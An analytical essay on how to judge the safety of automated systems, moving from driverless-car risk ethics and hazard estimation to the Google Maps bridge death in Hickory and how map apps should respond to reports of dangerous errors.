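The simplest moral position is that the policy that leads to the fewest deaths is best. Koopman's school-crossing cars pass this test, and they still pass if we count years of life lost instead of deaths. Based on NHTSA's figures, Americans who died in traffic in 2006 lost an average of about 40 years of life. If each child in Koopman's example loses 70 years, the annual loss falls from 1.6 million years to 700,000.

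People who count lives are right that withholding a system also has victims. If a regulator rejected Koopman's cars, 30,000 more people would die each year, and nobody could say which ones. Similarly, NHTSA's airbag records list each infant who died, with an age in weeks or months and the model of the car, but the number of lives saved is only a statistical estimate. Koopman and colleagues expect the public and the courts to focus on the one person a driverless car kills rather than the people it saves. But those people matter just as much, even though nobody can identify them.

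However, someone who only wants to minimise deaths has no reason to accept 10,000 of them when the cars could be made to stop at red lights. Refusing to use the cars anywhere during the repair would lead to 2,500 additional deaths a month, so it would be better to use them at once but keep them away from school crossings until the repair was finished. The number of lives saved is a good reason to choose Koopman's cars over human drivers, but it doesn't justify leaving the fault in them.

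### Each person's prospects

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick asks instead whether one could justify a policy to each person separately, given that person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A vaccine may be certain to kill a few children in a large population and still offer every child the best prospects. The children who die are unlucky, but nobody sacrificed them for the others.

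*Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) treats compulsory vaccination as a risk transfer because it harms a few vulnerable people while reducing deaths overall. Whether this conflicts with Frick's view depends on whether doctors can tell who is vulnerable. If they can't, vaccination improves everyone's prospects, but if they can, it worsens those people's prospects, and doctors should exempt them. The airbag switch was an exemption of this kind for people who had to sit close to the steering wheel.

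Koopman's cars might pass Frick's test, because they cut deaths to a quarter of their former level and everyone is a child at some point. If all children used the dangerous crossings equally, each child's lifetime risk of dying on the road would also fall to a quarter. But if only a tenth of children used them, those children's lifetime risk would be two and a half times as high as before. If fewer than a quarter of children use the crossings, the cars make those children's prospects worse.

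So the result depends on how finely one divides people into groups. Almost any policy makes somebody's prospects worse if the groups are narrow enough, though it seems to benefit everyone if they are too broad. This could reward ignorance, because a company that never tests how its cars respond to people in yellow vests can sincerely claim that it is improving every pedestrian's prospects. Preventing this would require judging prospects by what the company could readily have found out. Frick also requires each later step of a policy to be justifiable to the people it affects. If a company learns after release that its cars put people in yellow vests at greater risk, it can't rely on the fact that release once looked like a good bet for everyone.

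### Consent and fair shares

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, starts from the idea that people have a right not to be endangered by others. Nobody could drive a car if that right were absolute. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson therefore considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive.

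This explains what is troubling about a robotaxi that protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Suppose that passengers now face a risk of 30 deaths per million people and pedestrians a risk of 10, and that there are equally many of each. Three designs could all halve the total:

| Design | Risk to passengers | Risk to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reductions | 20 | 0 |
| Equal risks | 10 | 10 |
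| Risk transfer | 0 | 20 |

Someone who only counts lives has no preference among the three approaches. Menon and Alexander call the first "fairness in improvement" and the second "fairness in outcome", and both have some merit. The third doubles the risk to people who may never ride in a robotaxi. Menon and Alexander would require the developer to justify explicitly transferring risk to them, even though the total risk has fallen.

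Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far, because a single pedestrian could veto both driverless cars and human drivers. Menon and Alexander suggest that certifying a car might include explaining the ethical principles behind its behaviour, since people near the car usually don't know those principles. An explanation falls well short of consent, but it would let pedestrians and road workers object.

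Hansson's test is also hard to apply to a single product. A road worker might lose a little from robotaxis but gain much more from ambulances, safer machinery and other risky things that society allows. The test is more useful for judging a whole set of rules than for deciding whether a company may release a particular car.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and on this view induced deaths should count for more than unresolved ones. This would break the tie between the two invented collision-avoidance systems. If an induced collision is twice as bad as an unresolved one, System A scores 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 and System B scores 20 + 2 × 80 = 180, so A is better.

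Systems A and B are both still much better than the 1,000 near-collisions without a system. Rejecting System B altogether would make sense only if an induced collision were more than 12 times as bad as an unresolved one. For System A, it would have to be more than 91 times as bad. In 1996, someone who thought causing a death was six times as bad as failing to prevent one could reasonably have rejected passenger airbags. By 2009, they would have had to think it was more than about 95 times as bad to reject airbags.

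There is no agreed figure for how much more weight to give harm a system causes than harm it prevents. The extra weight can't be infinite, or it would rule out airbags, TCAS and most vaccines. There is a case for giving no extra weight when regulators make the decision, because banning a system is also an act, and a regulator can foresee that people will die as a result.

Robotaxis complicate the distinction further, because harm that a car causes isn't always induced. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian whom a human driver would also have hit, it has caused the injury, but the pedestrian would have been injured anyway. Because its software is doing the driving, a robotaxi company can rarely say, as an airbag manufacturer can, that its product merely failed to save someone in a severe crash. Koopman would set blame aside and ask whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash.

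### The German ethics commission

In 2017 an ethics commission at Germany's transport ministry issued rules for automated driving that combined several of these ideas. Koopman and Widen trace positive risk balance to the second rule, which says that licensing a system is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. The ninth rule forbids weighing one person's life against another's in an unavoidable crash, or sacrificing bystanders to save a car's occupants. But the commission allowed that reducing the number of innocent people hurt might sometimes be justifiable.

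So it accepted comparisons of total harm when regulators license a system, but mostly rejected them when a car is about to hit someone. This fits the common belief that a good record doesn't entitle anyone to sacrifice a bystander. But engineers write the software long before any crash. Menon and Alexander discuss a car that keeps away from trucks by driving closer to small cars. It doesn't choose a victim on any particular trip, but over millions of trips it would move risk from its own passengers to people in small cars. Crashes that force a choice of victim should be rare, as Koopman and Widen point out, so ordinary decisions like this one probably matter more.

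The commission's third rule is more useful here. It allows the remaining risks of a system with a positive risk balance if they are "technologically unavoidable". Koopman's cars would fail this test, because engineers know how to make a car stop at a red light. The original airbags would have failed it too, once manufacturers could make weaker ones that protected adults just as well.

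## Can a developer really not know which mistakes will matter?

Engineers can only remove faults that they know about or could have found, so the claim that nobody can predict which mistakes will matter is important. Developers who make this claim may mean that they don't know which trip will go wrong, or that they don't know which kinds of error are dangerous. The first is nearly always true, but the second doesn't follow from it and is often false.

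### Which trip, and which kind of error

Suppose that on one robotaxi trip in 100,000, the car drives into a newly closed lane. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week, roughly as many as Waymo's, would average five of these incidents a week. The chance of a week with none is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. The company can therefore be almost certain that the mistake will happen next week, even though it can't predict which trips or passengers will be affected.

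A life insurer is in the same position. It doesn't know which customers will die this year, but it asks whether they smoke because smokers are more likely to die.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI and briefly mentions a "flaming rat disaster". The phrase refers to an American court case in which a worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline near a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the vapour exploded. Anyone could have predicted that gasoline vapour near a flame might explode, even though nobody could have predicted that a rat would ignite it.

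The paper argues that if people know that a type of AI model behaves erratically, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk of using it, whatever disaster results. That may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the category is too broad to help an engineer, who can't test for "erratic behaviour" in general. "Drives into closed lanes" is a more useful category because an engineer can test for it and fix it, and it still covers many different trips.

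### The four areas of ISO 21448

Car engineers who use the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. The examples in this table are for a robotaxi.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: lanes closed by a road crew, once cars have driven into them | Area 1: an ordinary red light |
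| Unknown | Area 3: wet concrete, before a car has sunk into it | Area 4: a horse-drawn carriage that nobody has tested but the car would handle well |

Before anything has gone wrong, engineers list the dangerous things the vehicle could do, such as braking for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues explain that engineers can drop a behaviour from the list only if every hazard it could lead to is either harmless or generally controllable. For the rest, they look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that cause the behaviour. ISO gives the example of a road sign that an automatic braking system mistakes for a vehicle ahead. The engineers can then improve the system, restrict where it works or have it hand over control.

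They then test the known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones, for example by driving test fleets for long periods or randomly varying simulated situations. A newly found hazardous situation moves from area 3 to area 2, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes in a safety case for a pedestrian braking system. A successful repair then moves it to area 1.

Good testing therefore makes the list of known hazards longer, at least for a while. A company could keep the list short by not looking very hard, so a short list is reassuring only if it comes with a record of the search.

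*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of each area represents the number of situations, not their risk. One common, deadly situation can matter more than a thousand rare ones that cause only scrapes. The developer has to evaluate the risk of known situations explicitly and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this remaining risk. But it doesn't set a number for "low enough", so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different risks.

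Software can now do some of the searching in area 3, which used to depend heavily on human imagination. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) had a language model write unusual test situations from a description of a system and its surroundings. A second model critiqued their realism, and a simulator ran them. If a situation caused trouble, the first model wrote more like it, and otherwise it tried something different. Hodge and colleagues report that this found more hazards than their baseline methods. A simulator still has to represent wet concrete properly before a simulated car can sink into it, but because the framework ran on a laptop, a large company can no longer say that an automated search would have been too expensive to try.

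### Ranking errors before they happen

A map app may show the wrong opening time for a café, or a bridge that a flood has washed away. The fault is much the same in both cases, a once-correct record that nobody has updated, but only the missing bridge is likely to kill someone.

The developer can work this out without knowing which records are wrong. For each type of record, it can ask what would happen if the entry were false and whether the driver would notice in time:

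| Wrong entry | Worst likely result | Would the driver notice in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Café opening time | A wasted trip | No, but it hardly matters |
| Speed limit | A fine, or a faster crash | Usually, from road signs |
| Direction of a one-way street | A head-on collision | Usually, from signs and parked cars |
| Bridge that no longer exists | A fatal fall | Perhaps not, at night |

These are essentially the severity and controllability questions that car engineers ask. The developer can use the answers to decide which records to check most often and which users' error reports to read first, but not to work out how many bridges are missing.

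The ranking also depends on the situation. A wrong opening time could be dangerous if it is for the only fuel station on a desert road, or for an emergency clinic. Those exceptions are fairly easy to predict too. Developers of other systems can rank mistakes in the same way. For example, the developer of a crossing app can tell before any accident happens that false "walk" signals are worse than missed ones.

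Average error can hide these differences. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how noise in sensor data affects a driving model, and sorts the resulting failures into six bands of severity. Two types of disturbance can push the car the same average distance off its planned path but carry different risks, if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones. Looking at situations separately can also show that a rule is too strict. A single noise limit for all driving was more cautious than necessary in four of the six situations studied.

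A developer also needs some idea of how likely each kind of error is. If it ranked errors only by severity, it could spend years on rare disasters while neglecting ordinary crashes. But estimating the likelihood of kinds of error it has never seen sounds impossible.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of incident will turn up without knowing what they will be. The method, called the Good–Turing estimate, was Alan Turing's idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't recorded.

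Suppose a developer has logged 400 incidents and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of those kinds have occurred only once. Then:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all incidents = 30 / 400 = 7.5%

We can see why this works by removing one incident from the log at random. Its kind is missing from the other 399 only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 30 of the 400 incidents. If the next incident arises in the same way as the earlier ones, it should be of a new kind about as often.

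*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to software testing, on the theory that the rare kinds testers have found are evidence about the even rarer kinds they haven't. Böhme tried it on six programs, using a tool that feeds software many automatically generated inputs, for more than eight months of total running time. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the tool doesn't choose its inputs entirely at random.

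The 7.5% is a share of incidents, not of trips. If one trip in 10,000 leads to an incident, about one in 133,000 leads to an incident of a new kind. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week would have about 50 incidents, three or four of them of a new kind. If 200 of the 400 logged incidents had each been the only one of their kind, the estimate would be 50%, and the developer would have barely started to learn how its system fails.

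The estimate can easily be too low. A standard formula gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

0.075 + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4 / 0.05) / 400) ≈ 0.33

So 400 incidents can't rule out that a third of future ones will be new. Reducing the margin between the estimate and this upper limit to five percentage points would take about 10,000 incidents. However, limits of this type are very cautious. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with them in 1,000 simulated rounds of testing, and the true figure never exceeded those limits.

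The formula also ignores the temptation to check the figure every day and stop testing on the first good day, which will sometimes be good only by luck. Li and colleagues offer a method that allows for repeated checking. It treats testing as a series of bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. A bet wins when a test session passes without a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop once the total winnings are too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

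### When the estimate misleads

The calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. That may not hold after a major software update, because the 400 incidents involved the old version.

Moving to a new city can break it too, though the developer can sometimes correct for the difference. Suppose 10% of trips were in rain in the old city and 30% will be in the new one. Each one-off incident in rain should then count three times, and each one in dry weather should count 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78 times. If 12 of the 30 one-offs happened in rain, the weighted total is 12 × 3 + 18 × 0.78 = 50. The developer should therefore expect new kinds of incident about two-thirds more often per trip than the unweighted count of 30 would imply. But if it never snowed in the old city, the developer can't use weighting to estimate what will happen in snow.

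Duplicate reports and unnoticed failures also distort the estimate. If two people reported every incident and the developer counted both reports, no kind of incident would appear only once, and the estimate would fall to zero. When an AI model does the checking, Li and colleagues have people recheck a random sample of its decisions. In one of their tests, this cut human checks from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions the developer had to run from 3,045 to 8,943.

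The result also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied a version of the estimate to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities more finely, by sensor tilt and movement intensity, produced 78 categories and a larger share of situations with too little data. With even finer categories, about 95% of situations had too little. That figure probably reflects how finely the data were divided as much as any danger. A developer could also bring the estimate close to zero by putting every incident under "drove badly". Li and colleagues sensibly suggest that a developer that repairs faults as it goes should count a failure as new if the existing repairs would not have prevented it.

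Finally, the basic estimate counts a scratched bumper the same as a death. The developer can partly fix this by counting only the serious one-offs. If two of the 30 could have killed someone, the chance that the next incident will be both new and potentially deadly is about 2 / 400, or 0.5%. That figure is rough because it rests on only two incidents, and even if there had been none, the risk might not be zero. Li and colleagues warn that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if some extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage.

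### What developers are right about

Developers have good reasons to say they can't foresee everything. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of situations a driverless car may meet "virtually infinite" in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). If a scene has 20 features, such as the weather, the road surface and the position of parked cars, and each can take five values, there are about 95 trillion (5²⁰) combinations. Some dangers appear only in combination. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that is hazardous only when other obstacles are in particular places.

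But most of those combinations don't need separate tests. The same 20 features produce only 4,750 pairs of values and 142,500 sets of three, which a simulator can cover. A developer can reasonably miss a failure that requires six unusual conditions at once, but missing one that requires rain and a closed lane is harder to excuse.

Companies can also learn from one another. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that link separate databases of driving situations so that developers can search them together. UN rules for automated lane keeping require that a system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and statistics on how often each situation occurs can help decide which situations count as foreseeable.

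A more difficult problem is that nobody wrote down much of what these systems do. Engineers can check a conventional program against its specification, but a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) identifies two obstacles for safety engineers: the gap between what people want from an AI system and what they specify, and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches its outputs. Habli considers the usual hazard analysis "feasible though challenging" for an AI with a narrow purpose, and much harder for a general-purpose model.

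Evidence from general-purpose models supports this. Li and colleagues studied about 5,000 sessions in which people used AI coding agents, and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At the start of testing, about 15% of sessions would have contained a failure of a kind not yet seen. That share fell slowly, and establishing that it was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. The developer of a medical chatbot therefore has a better excuse for missing an odd failure than the developer of an app that reads walk signals. But Habli also says that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. Some of their ignorance results from that choice, and they could reduce it by choosing particular uses and testing those.

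### Hindsight

Failures also look more predictable after they have happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people rated an event's actual outcome as 61% likely when they judged with hindsight, and 50% likely when they judged as if they didn't know it.

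The effect can be much larger when people assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for staff to watch a bridge in winter in case of a flood. According to Temple Law's *WHEN A JURY EASILY PREDICTS THE PAST* (2023), only 24% of those deciding beforehand wanted the staff, while 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had wrecked the bridge said the city should have hired them.

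Anyone who reads about a robotaxi driving into wet concrete and thinks the problem was obvious should be wary of hindsight. The best safeguard is to check what people wrote before the accident. Austin's school district sent Waymo a letter about school buses in October 2025, and researchers published laboratory work on children and airbags in the early 1970s. Those warnings didn't depend on hindsight. Where nobody gave such a warning, as may be true of wet concrete, the developer deserves the benefit of the doubt.

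### What a developer can fairly claim not to know

A developer can always say that it didn't know which trip would go wrong. Before release, it can also say that it doesn't know exactly how often its system will kill people, because measuring that takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. It can admit that it hasn't found every dangerous kind of error, but it should be able to estimate how often the undiscovered ones will turn up.

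A developer can say that it could not have known about a particular kind of error only if it looked for errors. At a minimum, it should have made a dated list of the dangerous things its system could do, ranked by consequence. It should have read its users' complaints and its competitors' accident reports, tested the system in ordinary combinations of difficult conditions, and searched automatically for unusual ones. It should also have set the highest acceptable chance of a new and potentially deadly failure before testing, and repeated the work after major updates and before entering a new city. The law has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but a developer that skipped this work can't honestly say that the error was impossible to find.

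Cruise's dragging accident is a difficult case because its engineers could hardly have predicted that a hit-and-run driver would throw a woman into the path of one of their cars. But a list of mistakes ranked by consequence might well have included "drives off after hitting someone", because that is terrible however the person came to be there. This is easy to say in hindsight, and only Cruise's hazard analyses from before October 2023 could show whether anyone had thought of it.

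Even a thorough search will miss something, so the developer also has to prepare for situations it didn't predict. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a car needs a reasonably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of its operating domain. ISO 21448 also requires the developer to have a way of monitoring the system in place before release, because once someone reports a new kind of failure, the developer can no longer say it didn't know.

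## What should a map app do when told of a dangerous error?

In September 2020, a resident of Hickory, North Carolina, used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that a local bridge had washed away years earlier. The resident wrote again in November, and Google confirmed that it was reviewing the report. On 30 September 2022, with the bridge still on the map, Philip Paxson drove off its broken edge and drowned.

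### The bridge over Snow Creek

Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in the dark and rain, through a neighbourhood he didn't know well. His Jeep fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and more than ten hours passed before anyone found him, his family's lawyers told WSOC-TV (2023).

Part of the bridge had collapsed in 2013, and nobody had repaired it. State troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs at the gap, Schoenbaum reported for the Associated Press. The highway patrol said somebody had removed the barricades after vandals damaged them, according to Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says* (2023). The county and the state transport department both told WCNC Charlotte (2023) that they had no authority to fix the bridge because the road is private. That may also help explain the map error, since no public body was responsible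 for telling Google that the bridge had collapsed.

In September 2023, Paxson's widow sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the companies and developer that she says were responsible for the bridge. The complaint includes emails in which Google acknowledged the 2020 reports. WCNC Charlotte also reviewed screenshots in which MapQuest, a competitor, showed a break in the road and Google Maps did not.

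Other claims are still allegations. The lawsuit alleges that Paxson was following Google's directions when he reached the bridge, and that Google did nothing after several people reported the danger. It also alleges that Google should have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. Google offered its sympathies and said it aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

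McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) explains that a jury would have to decide whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and breached it. North Carolina also recognises contributory negligence, a defence based on the victim's own carelessness. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) argues that Google should have responded better to its users but doubts that its failure to do so was negligent. Neither side appears to have announced a ruling, settlement or trial date by December 2026.

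According to an SFGATE story republished by Hiru News, Google Maps kept sending traffic over the bridge until the Thursday after the lawsuit, almost exactly three years after the first report. A lawsuit in the national news gets more attention than a user's message, so Google probably couldn't handle every report as quickly as it responded to the lawsuit. But the delay had little to do with how hard the map was to change.

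### "Death by GPS"

*Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) is the most systematic study of such accidents. The researchers used news reports because the police departments and national agencies they contacted had no database of accidents involving navigation devices. They searched an archive for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and duplicates, 158 separate incidents remained, in which 52 people died.

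Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and 51 of those involved only one vehicle. Typically, a driver hit a wall on a road that was too narrow or a truck hit a low bridge. Another 31 incidents left people stranded or stuck, sometimes for days on dirt roads in bad weather. Most of the rest were long detours. For example, some skiers set out for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived in Plagne, 715 km away.

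For 120 of the incidents, the articles had enough detail for Lin and colleagues to identify a technological cause:

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong details about a road, such as its surface, width or clearance height | 64 |
| Confusing spoken or visual instructions | 18 |
| Unsuitable or poorly explained choice of route | 18 |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 |
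| Address or place name linked to the wrong location | 7 |
| Missing or wrong roads and other objects | 5 |

The usual problem was therefore that the map included a road without enough information about it. Lin and colleagues suggest that companies should perhaps not add a road until they have good data on its surface and clearance height. Only three incidents involved a temporary blockage and two involved a bridge restriction, so errors like the one at Snow Creek seem to be a small part of the problem.

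More accurate maps wouldn't have prevented all of these accidents. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that wasn't essential for navigation. In the 63% of incidents where Lin and colleagues could tell whether the driver was local, 78% of drivers were away from their home area. Local people can often tell a route is wrong, as the neighbours of Paxson's friends could, but visitors depend much more on the app.

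### Are map apps safer than paper maps?

We can't judge how dangerous navigation apps are from the 52 deaths. Journalists are more likely to report a death than a scratched bumper, which makes the incidents look worse than they typically are. But when a driver dies alone, nobody may learn that an app was involved, so the count also misses deaths. Almost all the articles came from five English-speaking countries. Even with a complete count, we would need the number of trips people took with the apps to calculate a rate.

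To compare navigation technology with paper maps, we would also need to know how many people would have died using paper maps. Lin and colleagues point out that the technology has probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency services and keeping them from getting lost, but they didn't try to count those lives.

Map apps may well be safer than paper maps. Drivers who listen to directions don't have to unfold a map at the wheel, and taking fewer wrong turns means driving fewer miles. But nobody seems to have measured how safe driving would be without the apps, and the effects that matter most may never appear in the news. The 52 deaths in the study occurred over about seven years, or seven to eight a year. If navigation apps changed the number of American road deaths by just 0.1% in either direction, that would be about 40 deaths a year. The harm from ordinary distraction,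 or the benefit of driving fewer miles, could easily outweigh all the incidents in the study.

When deciding what to do about a reported error, the relevant alternative to Google Maps as it was is Google Maps with the error corrected. Google could have made that correction in September 2020 without giving up any of the app's benefits. The comparison with paper is of little use here. A paper map printed before 2013 would also have shown the bridge, but its publisher couldn't have corrected the copy in Paxson's car.

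### Later cases

Similar accidents have happened since. In November 2024, three men died near Bareilly in northern India when their car went off an incomplete bridge that a flood had partly washed away. Police believed a navigation app had directed the men there. As in Hickory, there was no adequate barrier, so the app and the people responsible for the road may both have failed.

On a mountain, a map app may direct people to a real place by a bad route. In July 2021, two Scottish organisations, the John Muir Trust and Mountaineering Scotland, warned that Google Maps was suggesting potentially fatal walking routes up mountains including Ben Nevis. Google had been sending drivers to the car park closest to the summit, although the usual path starts elsewhere. It then changed the directions to send them to the visitor centre.

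The Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a steep gravel road in Herisau where cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck. The road is closed to vehicles, but drivers follow their navigation systems instead of the signs. The researchers favour giving drivers more responsibility. That makes sense in Herisau, where drivers have signs to read, but it would have done much less for someone approaching an unmarked gap on a dark, wet night.

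### How an error gets corrected

Companies such as Google build maps from government road data, satellite and street-level photographs, users' phone movements, and reports from the public. Official information can appear quickly. In 2026, Google Maps renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" before the US government had finished the change, as Karl Bode reported on Techdirt's *google maps* page. A name is easier to verify than a missing bridge on a private road, because the government decides what it will call a lake.

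OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, lets anyone with an account edit it directly, and other volunteers correct mistakes afterwards. Google reviews many suggested changes before applying them. In *Google sued over collapsed bridge death*, a discussion among OpenStreetMap contributors, one commenter noted that the Hickory resident's suggestions had apparently got stuck in review or been turned down.

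Google has good reasons not to accept every report. Some users misread a sign or choose the wrong road, and others lie. Residents have reported fake accidents to Waze, a navigation app Google also owns, to keep commuters off their streets. A commenter in the message-board discussion *Google maps sued for drowning death* asked who would be liable if somebody falsely reported "bridge fixed!"

Scale is the other difficulty. Techdirt pointed out that Google tries to map the entire world and probably receives a very large number of edit requests. Google says it receives more than 20 million contributions a day, including reviews and photographs. If one in 10,000 of these, to use an invented share, concerned a road that may have become deadly, there would be 2,000 such reports a day. At ten minutes each, about 42 people working eight-hour days could check them. Finding those reports among the other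 contributions would take some work, but software can look for phrases such as "washed away", which the Hickory resident used. Google could then check the most dangerous reports promptly, even if the rest had to wait.

Phone data can also help, much as the lawsuit suggests. If phones that share their location normally cross a bridge twice a day, the chance of seeing no crossings for two weeks is e^(−28), or less than one in a trillion. The bridge might be closed for a harmless reason, but the app shouldn't send anyone across it. The test takes longer on a very quiet road. If there is normally one crossing a month, two weeks without any is almost no evidence of a closure, but seven years without any would be strong evidence.

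Vandals would also struggle to defeat this test by inventing a closure, because they can't stop everyone else's phones from crossing an open bridge. A few people can fake traffic, though, as the artist Simon Weckert did in 2020 when he pulled a cart of 99 phones through Berlin and created a false traffic jam on Google Maps.

### When is one report enough?

Google doesn't need to be sure that a bridge has gone before it stops sending people there. It should divert a driver when the expected loss from staying on the route is greater than the cost of the detour:

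chance of disaster × loss > cost of detour

Suppose that the loss is $1 million and the detour costs $5 in time and fuel. Then the threshold is:

5 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 200,000

The $1 million is only for illustration, and is low for a death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 2.6 million.

The chance of disaster depends on whether the report is true and on whether the driver would fail to notice the gap in time. Dividing the threshold by the second of these gives the minimum credibility that a report needs:

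| Chance that a driver doesn't notice the gap | How likely the report must be to be true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (dark, wet and unmarked) | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 (lit, with solid barriers) | 50% |

If one driver in 1,000 would fail to see that a bridge is out, even a report with a 1% chance of being true justifies a detour. A message that names the creek, says the bridge has washed away and comes from someone nearby is surely more likely than that to be true. If the site had good lights and barriers, the company could reasonably wait for confirmation. But it usually can't tell whether the barriers are still standing, and at Snow Creek they weren't.

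The bridge's history gives a very rough idea of the risk. If Google had directed 100 drivers a day over it for nine years, they would have made about 330,000 trips, with one reported death. The risk per trip would be slightly below the $1 million threshold but well above the $13 million one. The bridge was in a small private development, so there were probably far fewer drivers, and the risk to each was correspondingly higher. This estimate relies partly on hindsight, because nobody would be calculating the risk for this bridge if Paxson had survived.

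The extra driving on a detour adds negligible risk. At the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, five extra miles add a risk of about 1 in 17 million. But the detour needs to be a reasonable road. Literary Hub's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* describes people following their phones up an unfinished mountain road into a blizzard, and Lin and colleagues recommend considering the weather and the type of vehicle.

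Removing the bridge from the map is a bigger step than diverting traffic for a few days. If the report is false, the bridge may stay off the map until somebody complains, and until then deliveries and visitors have to take a longer route. So a company can add a temporary detour at once, check the report, and redraw the map only when it has better evidence.

### What if most reports are false?

The calculation holds even if a great many reports are false. Suppose Google receives 1,000 reports of missing bridges and 900 are wrong. It diverts traffic from each bridge for a week while it checks, which affects 50 trips a day per bridge.

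The 900 false reports cause 315,000 unnecessary detours, which cost about $1.6 million. The 100 true ones keep 35,000 trips away from a missing bridge. If one driver in 1,000 would have gone over the edge, the detours prevent 35 disasters, a benefit worth $35 million. The policy is worthwhile even though nine out of ten reports are false.

This could change if people learned that a single false report would clear their street of traffic for a week. The company can limit the damage by ending the detour as soon as enough phones cross the bridge, which would take minutes on a busy street. It can also give less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were wrong. A detour caused by a false report about a quiet road would last longer but inconvenience fewer people.

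A single report might be enough to start a detour, but ending one requires much stronger evidence. With the same numbers, the company should send drivers back only when the chance that the bridge is still missing is below 0.5%. The commenter who worried about a false "bridge fixed!" report was right, but that worry doesn't justify demanding the same proof before diverting anyone.

### Too many warnings

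An app could leave the route unchanged and show a warning, for example that one user has reported a missing bridge ahead. If reading the warning takes ten cents' worth of the driver's time and half of drivers act on it, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 5 million. By this estimate, a warning requires much less evidence than redrawing the map, and one unverified report is enough to justify it.

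But an app following this rule would issue many warnings, nearly all about sound bridges, and drivers would soon stop reading them. Lin and colleagues note that the general reminders to watch the road that many devices show at startup are already known to be ineffective. The harm done by a weak warning therefore includes making drivers more likely to ignore the next one.

A detour works even if the driver doesn't read or believe a warning. Someone going home from a party rarely minds which of two similar routes the app chooses. The people of Hickory had managed without the bridge since 2013, so there must have been another way out of the neighbourhood.

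The company can then save warnings for cases where avoiding the danger would require a long detour, such as a two-hour drive. It should tell the driver what was reported, how old the report is and whether anyone has confirmed it. A warning like "Bridge reported missing in September 2020, not yet checked" gives the driver a reason to slow down and look. The map could also mark roads with poor data, as nautical charts mark areas with unreliable surveys.

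### AI trip planners

Chatbots that plan trips are harder to correct, because they can make up a place that was never on any map. In 2025 a guide in Peru told the BBC about two tourists who were about to set out alone for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a nonexistent place that an AI tool had recommended. The guide was alarmed that they might end up high in the Andes with no phone signal. In January 2026, visitors were turning up in Weldborough, Tasmania, to look for nonexistent hot springs that a tour company had advertised in an AI-written article.

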